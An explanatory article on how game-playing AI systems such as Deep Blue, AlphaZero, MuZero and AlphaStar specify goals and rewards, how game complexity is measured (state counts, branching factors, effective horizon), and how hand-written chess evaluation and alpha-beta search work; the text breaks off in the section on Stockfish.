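# How game-playing AI systems differ in goal specification and environment complexity

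## What a game-playing system consists of

A game-playing AI system is a computer program that chooses actions in a game, such as chess, an Atari video game or the strategy game StarCraft II, to win or score well. Researchers like games because they offer what *An Introduction to General Game Learning* calls "a well contained environment to operate in", with a goal that anyone can check. Some programs work from formulas that people wrote by hand, others from little more than a record of wins and losses. The games differ too. Chess players see the whole board, for example, while a StarCraft player sees only part of the map.

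Game-playing programs are easier to compare when broken into the same parts: an environment, observations, actions, a stated goal, a way of choosing actions and, in most programs, a way of learning from experience.

### One move in chess

Suppose a chess program playing White has a knight on e5 that can capture an undefended black rook on f7. It is White's turn, and the program has to decide whether to take the rook.

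The *environment* is everything outside the program that its actions affect and its observations come from. In a board game, this is the board, the rules and the opponent. The *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. In chess, people use the term to mean the position and leave out the opponent's thoughts. The state must include more than the placement of the pieces, because castling rights and draws by repetition depend on earlier moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. For chess, its network receives the last eight board positions, plus separate inputs for castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress.

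An *observation* is the information the program receives. In chess, it is effectively the same as the state. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that in StarCraft II, the program receives data on enemy units only where its own units can see them. This is called *partial observability*, and it also occurs in poker, where some cards are hidden.

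An *action* is a choice that the program can send to the environment. AlphaZero represents a chess move as the square from which to pick up a piece and one of 73 ways of moving it. This gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero. Our capture is represented as the square e5 and one of eight knight's jumps. This representation doesn't include the captured rook, which the environment removes under the rules of chess once the knight has landed.

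Somebody has to choose this list of actions, and a different list makes a different task. *An Introduction to General Game Learning* considers a program that plays chess through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. It would first have to learn that the "y" key does nothing and that clicks on two neighbouring pixels make the same move.

### Choosing the move

The quickest way to choose an action is to use a *policy*, a rule or trained network that turns observations into actions. Given the position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for every move. A policy trained on many positions with undefended rooks would probably assign a high probability to capturing the rook.

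In our position that would be a mistake, because the knight on e5 guards f3, a square next to White's king. Once the knight leaves, Black's queen can move to f3 and give checkmate. A program can find this out by *search*, which means working out possible continuations before acting. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, compares search to the look-ahead that many human players do in their heads.

Search rarely gets as far as the end of the game, so the program has to stop somewhere and put a number on an unfinished position. It does so with an *evaluation function*, a formula or network whose score stands in for the unknown final result. Write E(a, b) for the score of the position after White's move a and Black's reply b, with high numbers good for White. Black will presumably pick the reply that is worst for White, so the value of White's move is

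V(a) = the minimum of E(a, b) over all replies b.

If White captures the rook, most replies leave White a rook ahead, which is usually counted as about five pawns. But one queen move wins the game for Black, and losing the game scores lower than any loss of material. The minimum score after the capture is therefore a loss, so the program should not capture the rook. The method called *minimax* alternates between taking minima and maxima over as many moves as time allows.

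Plain minimax tries every move, since one that looks harmless may be the refutation. *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method in AlphaZero, samples continuations instead and, as Plaat puts it, deliberately misses some. It mostly explores moves to which the network gives a high probability or score, and it averages the evaluations it collects, whereas minimax takes the highest or lowest. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax carries the largest error up to the move under consideration.

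Either kind of search needs a way to predict the result of a move. For chess, a programmer can write down the rules. Where nobody has done so, the program can use a *learned model*, a network trained to predict what the environment will do. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts the move to play, the likely winner and any points scored along the way. It did not have to reproduce the board, so it could lose track of whether a rook was still on f7 as long as those three predictions were correct.

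### Three things that people call the goal

Most confusion about what a game-playing program is "trying" to do comes from using one word for the game's winning condition, the number the program optimises, and its builders' purpose.

The *win condition* is the rule that determines who has won when a game ends. In chess, it is checkmate. This rule doesn't mention rooks, and it can't be used to evaluate a move that captures one if the game continues afterward.

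The program therefore works with an *optimised signal*, a number that it can compute or receive and that it tries to make large. In an engine with a hand-written evaluation, this is the evaluation function. Silver and colleagues describe how the chess engine Stockfish worked in 2016. People defined features of a position, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and the safety of the king, and each feature f had a weight w, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The evaluation was the weighted sum

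v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Capturing a rook raises the material terms at once, whatever happens two moves later. It takes the search to correct for that.

In a learning system, the signal is a *reward*, a number that the system receives at each step and is trained to accumulate. For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues set the reward at 0 for every move before the last, so taking a rook earns nothing, and then at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This matches the win condition about as closely as a signal can. A learned evaluation, usually called a *value function*, is a forecast of this reward and adds no separate goal, whereas the weights in Stockfish's sum were partly human opinions about what tends to win.

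In Atari games the fit is looser, even though the reward comes from the game's own score. The system maximises a discounted sum,

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

in which u₁, u₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount, is 0.997. A point that lies a thousand decisions away then counts for about a twentieth of a point won now (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05). Someone who reads the score off the screen at the end makes no such deduction.

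Designers can also add rewards for intermediate progress to make learning faster, a practice called *reward shaping*. For example, they could give a chess program a small reward for every capture, so that it has something to learn from before the game ends. In our example, the program would receive this reward for the knight's capture, one move before the mate.

The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted, and it need not appear anywhere in the program. In DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, the intended goal and the signal used in training deliberately differed for some agents. These agents, called "exploiters", were trained to find the weaknesses of others. According to DeepMind's own account, *AlphaStar* (2019), their purpose was to help the main agent grow stronger, not to maximise their wins against all players. The win condition was StarCraft's ordinary one, but for one type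 of exploiter the signal was winning against the current main agents only. No exploiter was rewarded directly for what the designers wanted, a main agent with fewer weaknesses.

Some programs are not told the goal of the game. *An Introduction to General Game Learning* treats finding the goal as a separate task and says there is no simple way to confirm that a program has found the true one. The program can try to increase any number visible on the screen, or it can watch people play and guess their goal. After watching a few hundred chess games, a program might well wrongly conclude that the goal is to capture pieces. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), describes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI models play unfamiliar games without written instructions and must infer what counts as success.

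### Changing with experience

Programmers improve a program with hand-written rules and evaluations by editing it. *Reinforcement learning* automates part of that work through trial and error. The system acts and receives rewards, and a training procedure adjusts its network to make the actions that led to more reward more likely.

Suppose that an early version of AlphaZero's network gives White a value of v = +0.6 in our position, takes the rook and gets mated, so the outcome is z = −1. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², here (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, which lowers the value for this position and similar ones. A second term in the same formula shifts the policy's move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest. If the search has found the queen's reply, the capture becomes less probable the next time, even before any search begins.

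A system can generate its own training games through *self-play*, in which it plays against current or earlier copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and nobody needs to supply human games. AlphaZero started from random moves and learned only through self-play. AlphaStar started with *imitation learning*, in which the network learns to predict what human players did in recorded games, and then moved on to reinforcement learning.

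Learning during training is different from learning during a match. Vinyals and colleagues tested saved snapshots of AlphaStar against human players. A snapshot can respond to events within a game because its network takes in everything observed since the start, but losing a game does not change its weights.

A *language-model agent* gets its abilities from a model trained on large amounts of text, and often images, before it plays the game. Software called a *harness* feeds the model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In our example, the harness might write out the position, ask for a move, receive "knight takes f7" and move the piece. The goal can be a sentence in plain English. Luo and colleagues point out that such a sentence carries over from game to game more easily than the controls do. An agent may correctly work out that it needs wood to make a tool but still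 be unable to recognise the tree in front of it. The agent can also improve by consulting notes on earlier attempts, without any change to its weights.

### Three families of systems

Luo and colleagues ask, for every system, what the game or workflow supplies and what the AI must supply itself. The answers separate three families fairly well, and one system can represent each.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of the 1990s, is an example of an engine with hand-written rules and evaluations. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, list a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among its main ingredients. According to slides on the Deep Blue chip from the Hot Chips conference, the aim was to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip.

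MuZero, the DeepMind system that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, is an example of an agent that plays many games. It uses one algorithm for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, which learns a model of each game and searches with that model.

AlphaStar is a representative agent for real-time strategy games, in which players do not take turns and must manage an economy and an army at once. Its network trained first on human games and then against a population of other agents. It chooses each action directly from what it has observed so far.

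| System | Who supplies the rules? | Who supplies the goal? | Who supplies the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Programmers write them into the machine | The win condition of chess, plus an evaluation function that people designed | People, through the evaluation terms and the game database; search picks the particular move |
| MuZero | The game enforces them; the system learns a model for its search | The game's result or score, as a reward | The system, through its own play and search |
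| AlphaStar | The game enforces them; the network has no written copy | Winning, plus rewards that designers added for following human strategies | Human players at first, then training against other agents |

Schrittwieser and colleagues are referring to MuZero's search when they write that it plays "without any knowledge of the game rules". AlphaZero's search uses written rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves in it, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. The software still gives MuZero the legal moves in the actual position on the board, and the game still enforces the rules and provides the reward. In our example, MuZero would be given the knight's move to f7 as a legal move from the outset, but it would have to learn from experience that a queen on f3 ends the game.

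AlphaZero also shows that the families overlap. Its designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, as Deep Blue's did, but no evaluation terms from books, so it learned to evaluate positions entirely through self-play, as MuZero did. It also falls between a specialist and a player of many games. The same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game.

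## How the complexity of a game is measured

Researchers usually compare the difficulty of games by counting either the positions that can occur or the ways a game can unfold. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, defined both counts and estimated them for a dozen board games, including chess and Go. The counts are hard to interpret because some games with enormous counts turned out to be easy for computers.

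### Positions, moves and whole games

The *state-space size* of a game is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to count exactly. Each of its nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Players alternate and crosses go first, so the number of crosses must equal the number of noughts or exceed it by one, which reduces the count to 6,046. Play also stops when a player gets three in a row, so excluding positions that require a move after a win leaves 5,478.

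The *branching factor*, b, is the average number of moves open to a player. If a game lasts d moves, counting each side's moves separately, the *game-tree size* is roughly bᵈ. This measure counts sequences of moves, so it includes a position once for each route to it. Tic-tac-toe has nine first moves, eight replies and so on, which makes 9! = 362,880 sequences for its 5,478 positions.

For chess, Allis used an average of 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game, which gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible sequences of moves. For Go he used 250 and 150, which gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰. *Alpha-beta search*, a version of minimax that skips moves once they can no longer affect the choice, needs to examine only about the square root of the number of sequences if it tries the best moves first. For chess that is still around 10⁶², far too many for any program to search.

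Counting chess positions is harder because it requires deciding which arrangements are legal. Claude Shannon's 1950 formula gave roughly 10⁴³. According to *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames*, the formula counted positions with pawns on the first rank and omitted those that follow a capture or a promotion. Allis thought 10⁴³ was too low and assumed about 10⁵⁰. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, constructed a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that contains every legal one and drew two million at random. For each, he and his helpers produced either a game that leads to it or a proof that no such game exists. About 5.5% of the sample was legal, which gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a margin of error below 1%. Shannon's figure was therefore too low, as Allis thought, but Allis's own figure was about 200,000 times too high.

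The number of legal positions in Go is known exactly. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so the upper limit is 3³⁶¹, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² (MathWorld). A position is legal only if every connected group of stones touches an empty point. About 1.2% of arrangements, or roughly 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰, meet this condition. Tromp (2016) announced the exact count in *Number of Go positions computed at last*.

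Estimates of the number of possible states in StarCraft depend heavily on the assumed number of units. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, considers the original game, the predecessor of the one AlphaStar plays. On a map of 128 × 128 squares, a unit has 16,384 possible locations. With 400 units, locations alone give 16,384⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁸⁵ states, not counting health or energy. But according to the survey, a map may hold from 50 to 400 units, and with 50 the same calculation gives about 10²¹¹.

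Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, is enormous before the first move. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on 40 squares. Pieces of the same rank are interchangeable, for example the eight scouts and the six bombs, so the number of different set-ups is

40! ÷ (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³.

Two players together have the square of that, about 2 × 10⁶⁶.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) studies a shortened version of the Atari game Freeway. It covers the first 50 decisions, with three possible actions at each, so there are 3⁵⁰ possible sequences of actions.

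| Game | What the figure counts | Size | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Legal positions | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | Tromp: random sample of two million positions |
| Chess | Sequences of moves | 10¹²³ | Allis: 35 moves per position, 80 moves per game |
| Go | Legal positions | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Tromp: exact computation |
| Go | Sequences of moves | 10³⁶⁰ | Allis: 250 moves per position, 150 moves per game |
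| Stratego | Opening set-ups of both players | 2 × 10⁶⁶ | Arithmetic from the number of pieces of each rank |
| Freeway (Atari), first 50 decisions | Sequences of actions | 7 × 10²³ | Three actions, 50 times, from Laidlaw and colleagues |
| StarCraft | Locations of 400 units | 10¹⁶⁸⁵ | Ontañón and colleagues: 16,384 squares for each unit |
| StarCraft | Joint orders in one frame | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ | Ontañón and colleagues: ten options for each of 50 to 200 units |

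The rows count different things, so the table doesn't rank the games by complexity. Stratego's figure covers only the opening set-ups, for instance, while the chess figure covers every position up to checkmate.

### Large games that turned out to be easy

Go-moku, or five in a row, has up to 10¹⁰⁵ positions on a 15 × 15 board, far more than chess. Yet in 1992 Allis's program solved two versions of it, proving that the first player can always win. The game ends as soon as somebody completes a row, so a player who threatens to do so forces a reply. A chain of such threats leaves the defender with hardly any choice. The program could follow these chains many moves ahead without considering the 200 or so other empty squares.

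The size of a game tree can overstate how hard a game is to solve. The tree for nine men's morris has at least 10⁵⁰ sequences of moves, but they pass through only about 10¹⁰ positions, so a program can store the result for a position and reuse it whenever that position recurs. Ralph Gasser solved the game in 1993 by storing the results of middlegame and endgame positions in a database and searching forward through the opening.

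Solving a game is also much harder than playing it well. Allis saw almost no prospect of solving Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, although Othello programs had played at the level of the world champion since 1980. Arimaa is a similar case. Its designer wanted a game that was easy for people and difficult for computers, but Stanescu (2019) reports in *Outcome Prediction and Hierarchical Models in Real-Time Strategy Games* that programs eventually beat the best human players with techniques from chess and Go. He adds that Arimaa has no expert players, so it is hard to tell how strong those programs are.

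Computers took longer to play Go well than chess, and the size of the game is only part of the reason. Human players consider a handful of the 250 available moves because they recognise patterns. Allis attributed the weakness of Go programs in 1994 to their lack of such knowledge, which deep search could compensate for in chess but not in Go. A chess program can begin to evaluate a position by adding up the value of the pieces. Präntare (2018) points out in *An Introduction to Game-Playing Systems and StarCraft II* that Go has no obvious and efficient way to tell whether a position is on the path to victory. AlphaZero learned to evaluate Go positions through self-play, although the size of the game had not changed. Tromp told a correspondent that his count gave no clue to how difficult Go is to solve.

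### What the counts leave out

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* classifies task environments by properties such as whether the player can see the whole state and whether the environment changes while the player is thinking. These properties have little to do with size. The classification is useful for games because each property can remove something a planning method depends on.

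Minimax needs a known position to search from, but a Stratego player faces 1.4 × 10³³ possible enemy set-ups. A program can guess many complete positions, search each as if everything were visible and average the scores, but the average can make a position look better than it is. Suppose that the enemy has two unknown pieces left, a flag and a bomb, and that our last piece can attack either. Attacking the flag wins and attacking the bomb loses. The flag is visible in every guessed position, so the search always finds the winning attack and scores the situation as a certain win, although a real player would have to guess and would win only half the time.

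Hidden information also changes what counts as good play. In a game with full information, there is always a best move, and a player can make it every time, but Allis notes that with hidden information, optimal play may require a *mixed strategy*, in which the player picks among several moves at random with fixed probabilities. If a poker player bets only on strong cards, for example, opponents soon learn what a bet means. A search that returns one best move per position cannot produce a mixed strategy. In StarCraft, a player also has to send units to look at the enemy's base and cannot use them elsewhere in the meantime.

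Minimax assumes the opponent will make the worst reply for the program, but dice rolls are random. In a game with chance, the program has to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This makes alpha-beta pruning less effective, because one bad outcome is no longer enough to rule out a move. Chance also makes a fixed list of actions unreliable. In StarCraft, some actions succeed only some of the time, so a sequence that worked in one game may fail in the next. The Atari games in standard tests, by contrast, are deterministic after a start chosen from only 30 states. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a learner could therefore in principle succeed by memorising one sequence of button presses for each starting state.

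A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, whereas StarCraft runs in real time at 24 frames per second, or one every 42 milliseconds. A program that searched for three minutes, as a chess player might, would return a move for a state 4,320 frames out of date. StarCraft players also act at the same time, and their actions take time to complete. Minimax wrongly assumes that they take turns and that the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Ontañón and colleagues conclude that game-tree search needs some abstraction or simplification before it can be applied to games like StarCraft.

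The number of players matters because minimax treats one side's gain as the other's loss. A single-player Atari game has no opponent trying to minimise the player's score. With three or more rivals, a program that expects all the others to gang up on it will be too pessimistic and will miss chances to let them fight each other. One score per position is also not enough, because each player has a separate interest. Players on a team must also predict what their teammates will do. In Dota 2, for example, each player controls one of five heroes on a team trying to destroy the other team's base.

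The *horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and the outcome it affects, limits both search and learning. Ontañón and colleagues take 25 minutes as a typical StarCraft game, which is 36,000 frames at 24 frames per second, compared with 80 moves in chess. Searching ten frames ahead would cover less than half a second, but they estimate that a strategic plan lasts about three minutes, or thousands of frames. A learning system that loses has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions, such as a poor choice of what to build, caused the loss. The frame count overstates the number of decisions a player makes, because nobody acts on every frame. Präntare puts professionals at over 300 actions per minute, or roughly 7,500 in a 25-minute game.

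Actions may also be continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. A program cannot try every angle, so methods that list the available moves do not work. Designers usually limit the choice to a few fixed values. StarCraft presents a similar problem because its map positions are discrete but very fine. A map of 128 × 128 building squares has 512 × 512 = 262,144 smaller squares on which units can walk. Ontañón and colleagues allowed each unit only eight directions of movement in their estimate, which keeps the branching factor down but leaves out choices that the player has.

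### Fifty units in one instant

StarCraft's branching factor is so large because each move combines orders to many units. Suppose a player has 50 units and can give each one any of ten orders, such as walking north or attacking a particular enemy. Two units have 10 × 10 = 100 joint orders, three have 1,000, and 50 have 10⁵⁰. The player therefore has more options at a single instant than there are legal positions in chess. A computer that listed a billion joint orders every second would need 10⁴¹ seconds to list them all.

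Ontañón and colleagues call ten options per StarCraft unit a conservative estimate. A unit can have up to 43 actions and typically has 20 to 30, but many are unavailable for a while after use. At ten options each, 50 units give a branching factor of 10⁵⁰, and 200 units give 10²⁰⁰. Over 36,000 frames, even the lower figure gives a game tree whose size is a 1 followed by 1.8 million zeros. By contrast, five Dota 2 heroes with ten options each would have only 100,000 combinations of orders if one program controlled them all.

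A search that compares complete moves is impossible when 50 units each have 10 options, but the total of 10⁵⁰ joint orders exaggerates the difficulty. Most of these orders differ in trivial ways, such as whether one worker pauses for a frame. If the units did not interact, a program could choose for each separately and compare only 50 × 10 = 500 options. They do interact, because several units may need to attack the same target, so the difficulty lies somewhere between the two numbers. Agents for these games handle this by choosing the parts of an order one after another or by grouping units.

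### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict how much experience a system needs to learn a game. A game with A actions and T decisions has Aᵀ possible sequences of actions. In the worst case, only one sequence earns a reward, as with a combination lock, and a learner may have to try nearly all of them. But most games give some hints along the way, and the researchers' measure, the *effective horizon*, depends on how easily a simple procedure can pick up those hints.

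From the current state, the procedure tries every sequence of k actions. It follows each sequence with random play until the game ends, repeats this m times, and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, moves one step forward and starts again. With a small k, the procedure never plans far ahead, but random play can still show that some beginnings turn out better than others.

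Over the whole game this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps. The factor m can be written as a power of A, so the cost becomes T² × Aᴴ, where

H = k + (log m ÷ log A).

For each k, m is the smallest number of random continuations that gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The effective horizon is the lowest value of H across all k. It replaces T, the number of decisions in the game, in the exponent, so a 50-decision game with an effective horizon of 5 is far easier to learn than one with an effective horizon of 50.

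Two artificial games with the same number of action sequences can have very different effective horizons. The combination lock has an effective horizon of about T, no better than the worst case. In the second game, every correct action earns a point, and the effective horizon is close to 1 however long the game lasts. It stays close to 1 even if the player receives all the points at the end, because a correct first action still raises the average total under random play. Delaying the reward therefore does not necessarily make a game harder to learn. For the 50-decision version of Freeway, the worst-case formula gives an estimate of about 10²⁵ steps of experience, while the effective horizon, which is at most 10.2, gives about 2 × 10⁸. Real learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

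To test the measure more widely, the three researchers assembled 155 games: 67 shortened Atari games, 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid, and 55 levels from Procgen, a collection of computer-generated video games. The games lasted 10 to 200 decisions and offered 3 to 18 actions. The researchers used a program to list every state of each game, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate the measures directly. They then ran two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for five million steps per game. PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, found the best policy in 95 games, and DQN, which learns a value for each action, found it in 117.

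They compared the predicted amount of experience with the amount the algorithms needed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the games perfectly by difficulty. The error factor is how far off the typical prediction was, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation (PPO / DQN) | Typical error factor (PPO / DQN) |
|---|---|---|
| All action sequences | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
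| Number of states | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 |
| Random play needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 × 10⁶ / 3.9 × 10⁶ |
| Steps of planning needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 / 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵ / 8.0 × 10⁴ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 |

The two traditional counts ranked the games poorly. The researchers also used each measure to predict whether an algorithm would succeed within five million steps. For PPO, predictions based on the number of action sequences were right 63% of the time, but always guessing "success" would have been right in 95 of 155 cases, or 61%. Predictions based on the effective horizon were right 86% of the time. For DQN, the effective horizon again reached 86%, but two of the other measures reached 85%.

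The measure works because random play was surprisingly informative. In 104 of the 155 games, the action with the best average result under random play was always optimal. PPO solved 80 of these games (77%), but only 15 of the other 51. Random play would probably be less informative in a chess position with only one winning line, and the test included no game like chess. All 155 environments were deterministic, with discrete actions. The calculation also needs a complete table of states, which rules out full-length Atari games and more complex games such as StarCraft. For seven full-length Atari games, the researchers could only run the simple procedure itself. It beat both algorithms in two games and one of them in three more, which suggests that the idea carries over to longer games.

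The effective horizon also depends on how the designer specifies the reward, while the number of states and the number of action sequences do not. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid games using reward shaping that left the best policy unchanged. Those two counts predicted no change in difficulty. For PPO, the changes predicted by the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the measure that ignores later rewards. For DQN, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.70, so the effective horizon is not yet a reliable guide to how much a particular reward will help.

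## Chess engines and hand-written goals

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought chess was a good first problem for a thinking machine partly because it has a precise goal, checkmate. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he proposed a formula for scoring positions where nobody has won yet, based on advice that players give one another. Leading chess engines still used formulas of this kind in 2020.

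### Shannon's formula

A few games have a formula that gives the exact result of a position. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The formula uses the size of each pile written in binary, with the numbers lined up in columns. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move will lose. A machine with this formula can play perfectly by looking only one move ahead.

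Shannon thought that chess probably had no such formula, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated. He offered an approximation, which can be written as

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3n + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

Each letter on the right stands for White's total minus Black's. The pieces are kings (k), queens (q), rooks (r), bishops and knights together (n), and pawns (p). The letter w covers doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and m is mobility, the number of legal moves. The dots stand for further terms.

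Here is the calculation for a middlegame position in which White has an extra rook but fewer minor pieces and pawns:

| Feature | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Queens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rooks | 2 | 1 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Legal moves | 38 | 30 | +0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.8** |

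The formula puts White ahead by slightly less than a pawn, but this result depends on the weights. If the penalty for each weak pawn were a full point instead of half a point, the same position would score −0.2, putting Black ahead.

Shannon took the piece values from players' maxims and called the 0.5 and 0.1 weights "merely the writer's rough estimate". The weights are a human guess about which features tend to lead to checkmate. Shannon believed that such maxims were only statistically valid and that all of them probably had counterexamples.

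Unlike the other weights, the king's weight of 200 brings the win condition into the formula. Shannon treated checkmate as the loss of the king, so the king's value had to exceed all the other terms together. Even a player who promoted all eight pawns to queens would have only 103 points of other pieces. If the king were worth 50, a program might give it up to win enough material.

The formula also fails in the middle of an exchange. If White takes Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, the formula briefly shows White nine points ahead. Shannon proposed applying it only to quiet positions, where no piece is under serious attack, and following captures and checks until the position became quiet.

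Such a program does not learn from its mistakes, which Shannon considered its chief weakness. A programmer can change its style by editing the weights, for example by raising the penalty for weak pawns to make it play more cautiously. Shannon also imagined a second program that would adjust the weights based on game results, but he thought the known methods were impractical.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

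Shannon illustrated minimax with a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions to score. After each White move, Black chooses the reply with the lowest score. These lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move, which guarantees at least +1.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while scoring fewer positions. The program begins with White's first move, scores all three replies and finds that the minimum is +1. If the first reply to the second move scores −7, the program skips the other two, because they can't raise that move's value above −7 and White already has a move worth +1. If the first reply to the third move scores −6, it skips two more, so it scores five positions in total instead of nine.

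Alpha-beta pruning is named after two numbers that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the best score White has secured so far, and beta is the lowest score Black can hold White to. In a deeper tree, the program uses beta to skip White's options just as it used alpha to skip Black's.

The order in which the program examines moves determines how many positions it can skip. If it had taken the moves from worst to best (−7, −6, +1), it would have examined all nine positions, because every reply to each new move would have scored higher than the best result so far.

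With perfect ordering, b options at every turn and an even number d of half-moves (one player's turn each), the number of final positions to score falls from bᵈ to

2 × b^(d/2) − 1.

The exponent halves because the program needs to prove only two things. To show that White can get a certain score, it fixes one good move for White at each turn and tries every Black reply. To show that Black can prevent anything better, it fixes one good reply for Black at each turn and tries every White move. Each proof therefore branches only on one player's moves. The two proofs share one line of play, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice.

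| Half-moves ahead | Final positions with 35 options | Best case with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3.0 million |

At eight half-moves, the best case, in which the program always tries the best move first, requires about 750,000 times less work. No program achieves this all the time, because it would need to know the best move already. Engines make good guesses, for example by trying captures first or starting with the move that a shallower search ranked highest.

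Shannon calculated that a machine looking three moves ahead for each side would need about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per evaluation. His paper does not include alpha-beta, which would need only 53,999 evaluations with 30 options per turn and perfect ordering, or about a twentieth of a second on the same machine.

Shannon's solution was to search selectively, as people do. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. But a program that discards moves because they look bad may miss a winning sacrifice. Alpha-beta pruning discards a move only when the move provably cannot change the result, given the evaluation and the depth of the search.

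### Deep Blue

Deep Blue combined a hand-written evaluation with alpha-beta search on special hardware. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describe an evaluation that recognised roughly 8,000 patterns and gave each a value. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others involved several pieces, such as the pawns sheltering a king. They set most of the values by hand.

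A chip calculated this evaluation in two stages. The fast stage took one clock cycle and covered the terms with the largest values, mainly the placement of the pieces. The slow stage scanned the board column by column for subtler features. The chip skipped the slow stage if the fast score was so high or low that these features could not affect the alpha-beta search.

The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips in an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors. The processors searched the first part of the tree in software and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few half-moves. In long searches during the match, the system averaged 126 million positions per second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. With 35 options per turn and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta must evaluate about 3.7 billion final positions to look 12 half-moves ahead and 66 billion to look 13 ahead.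 Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12 half-moves in practice.

The program used *search extensions* to search important lines much more deeply. If one move was clearly better than every alternative, such as the only move that saved a queen, the program searched further beyond it than usual. Forcing moves also added credit to a line, and the program extended the line once it had enough credit. These extensions reduced the risk of stopping the search one half-move before a disaster. People therefore influenced which lines the program searched deeply as well as how it scored positions.

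Deep Blue had an opening book prepared by grandmasters and a database of about 700,000 grandmaster games. When the book ran out, Deep Blue used the database to give small bonuses to moves that strong players had often chosen with good results. These bonuses are another human guess about what leads to a win, this time based on statistics.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, when it already examined about 100 million positions per second. IBM then improved the chips and let the team adjust the evaluation between games, so the programmers applied any lessons from one game to the next. In May 1997, Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

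The match showed that hand-written terms and a very large search could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, but six games are too few to show which player was stronger. The match also does not show how much each part contributed, and the designers credit the chips, the extensions, the evaluation and the game database together.

### Stockfish replaces its formula

Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, used the same basic design on ordinary processors. Its developers wrote the evaluation by hand, but it depended less on opinion than Shannon's because they tested proposed changes over tens of thousands of games and kept those that helped the engine win.

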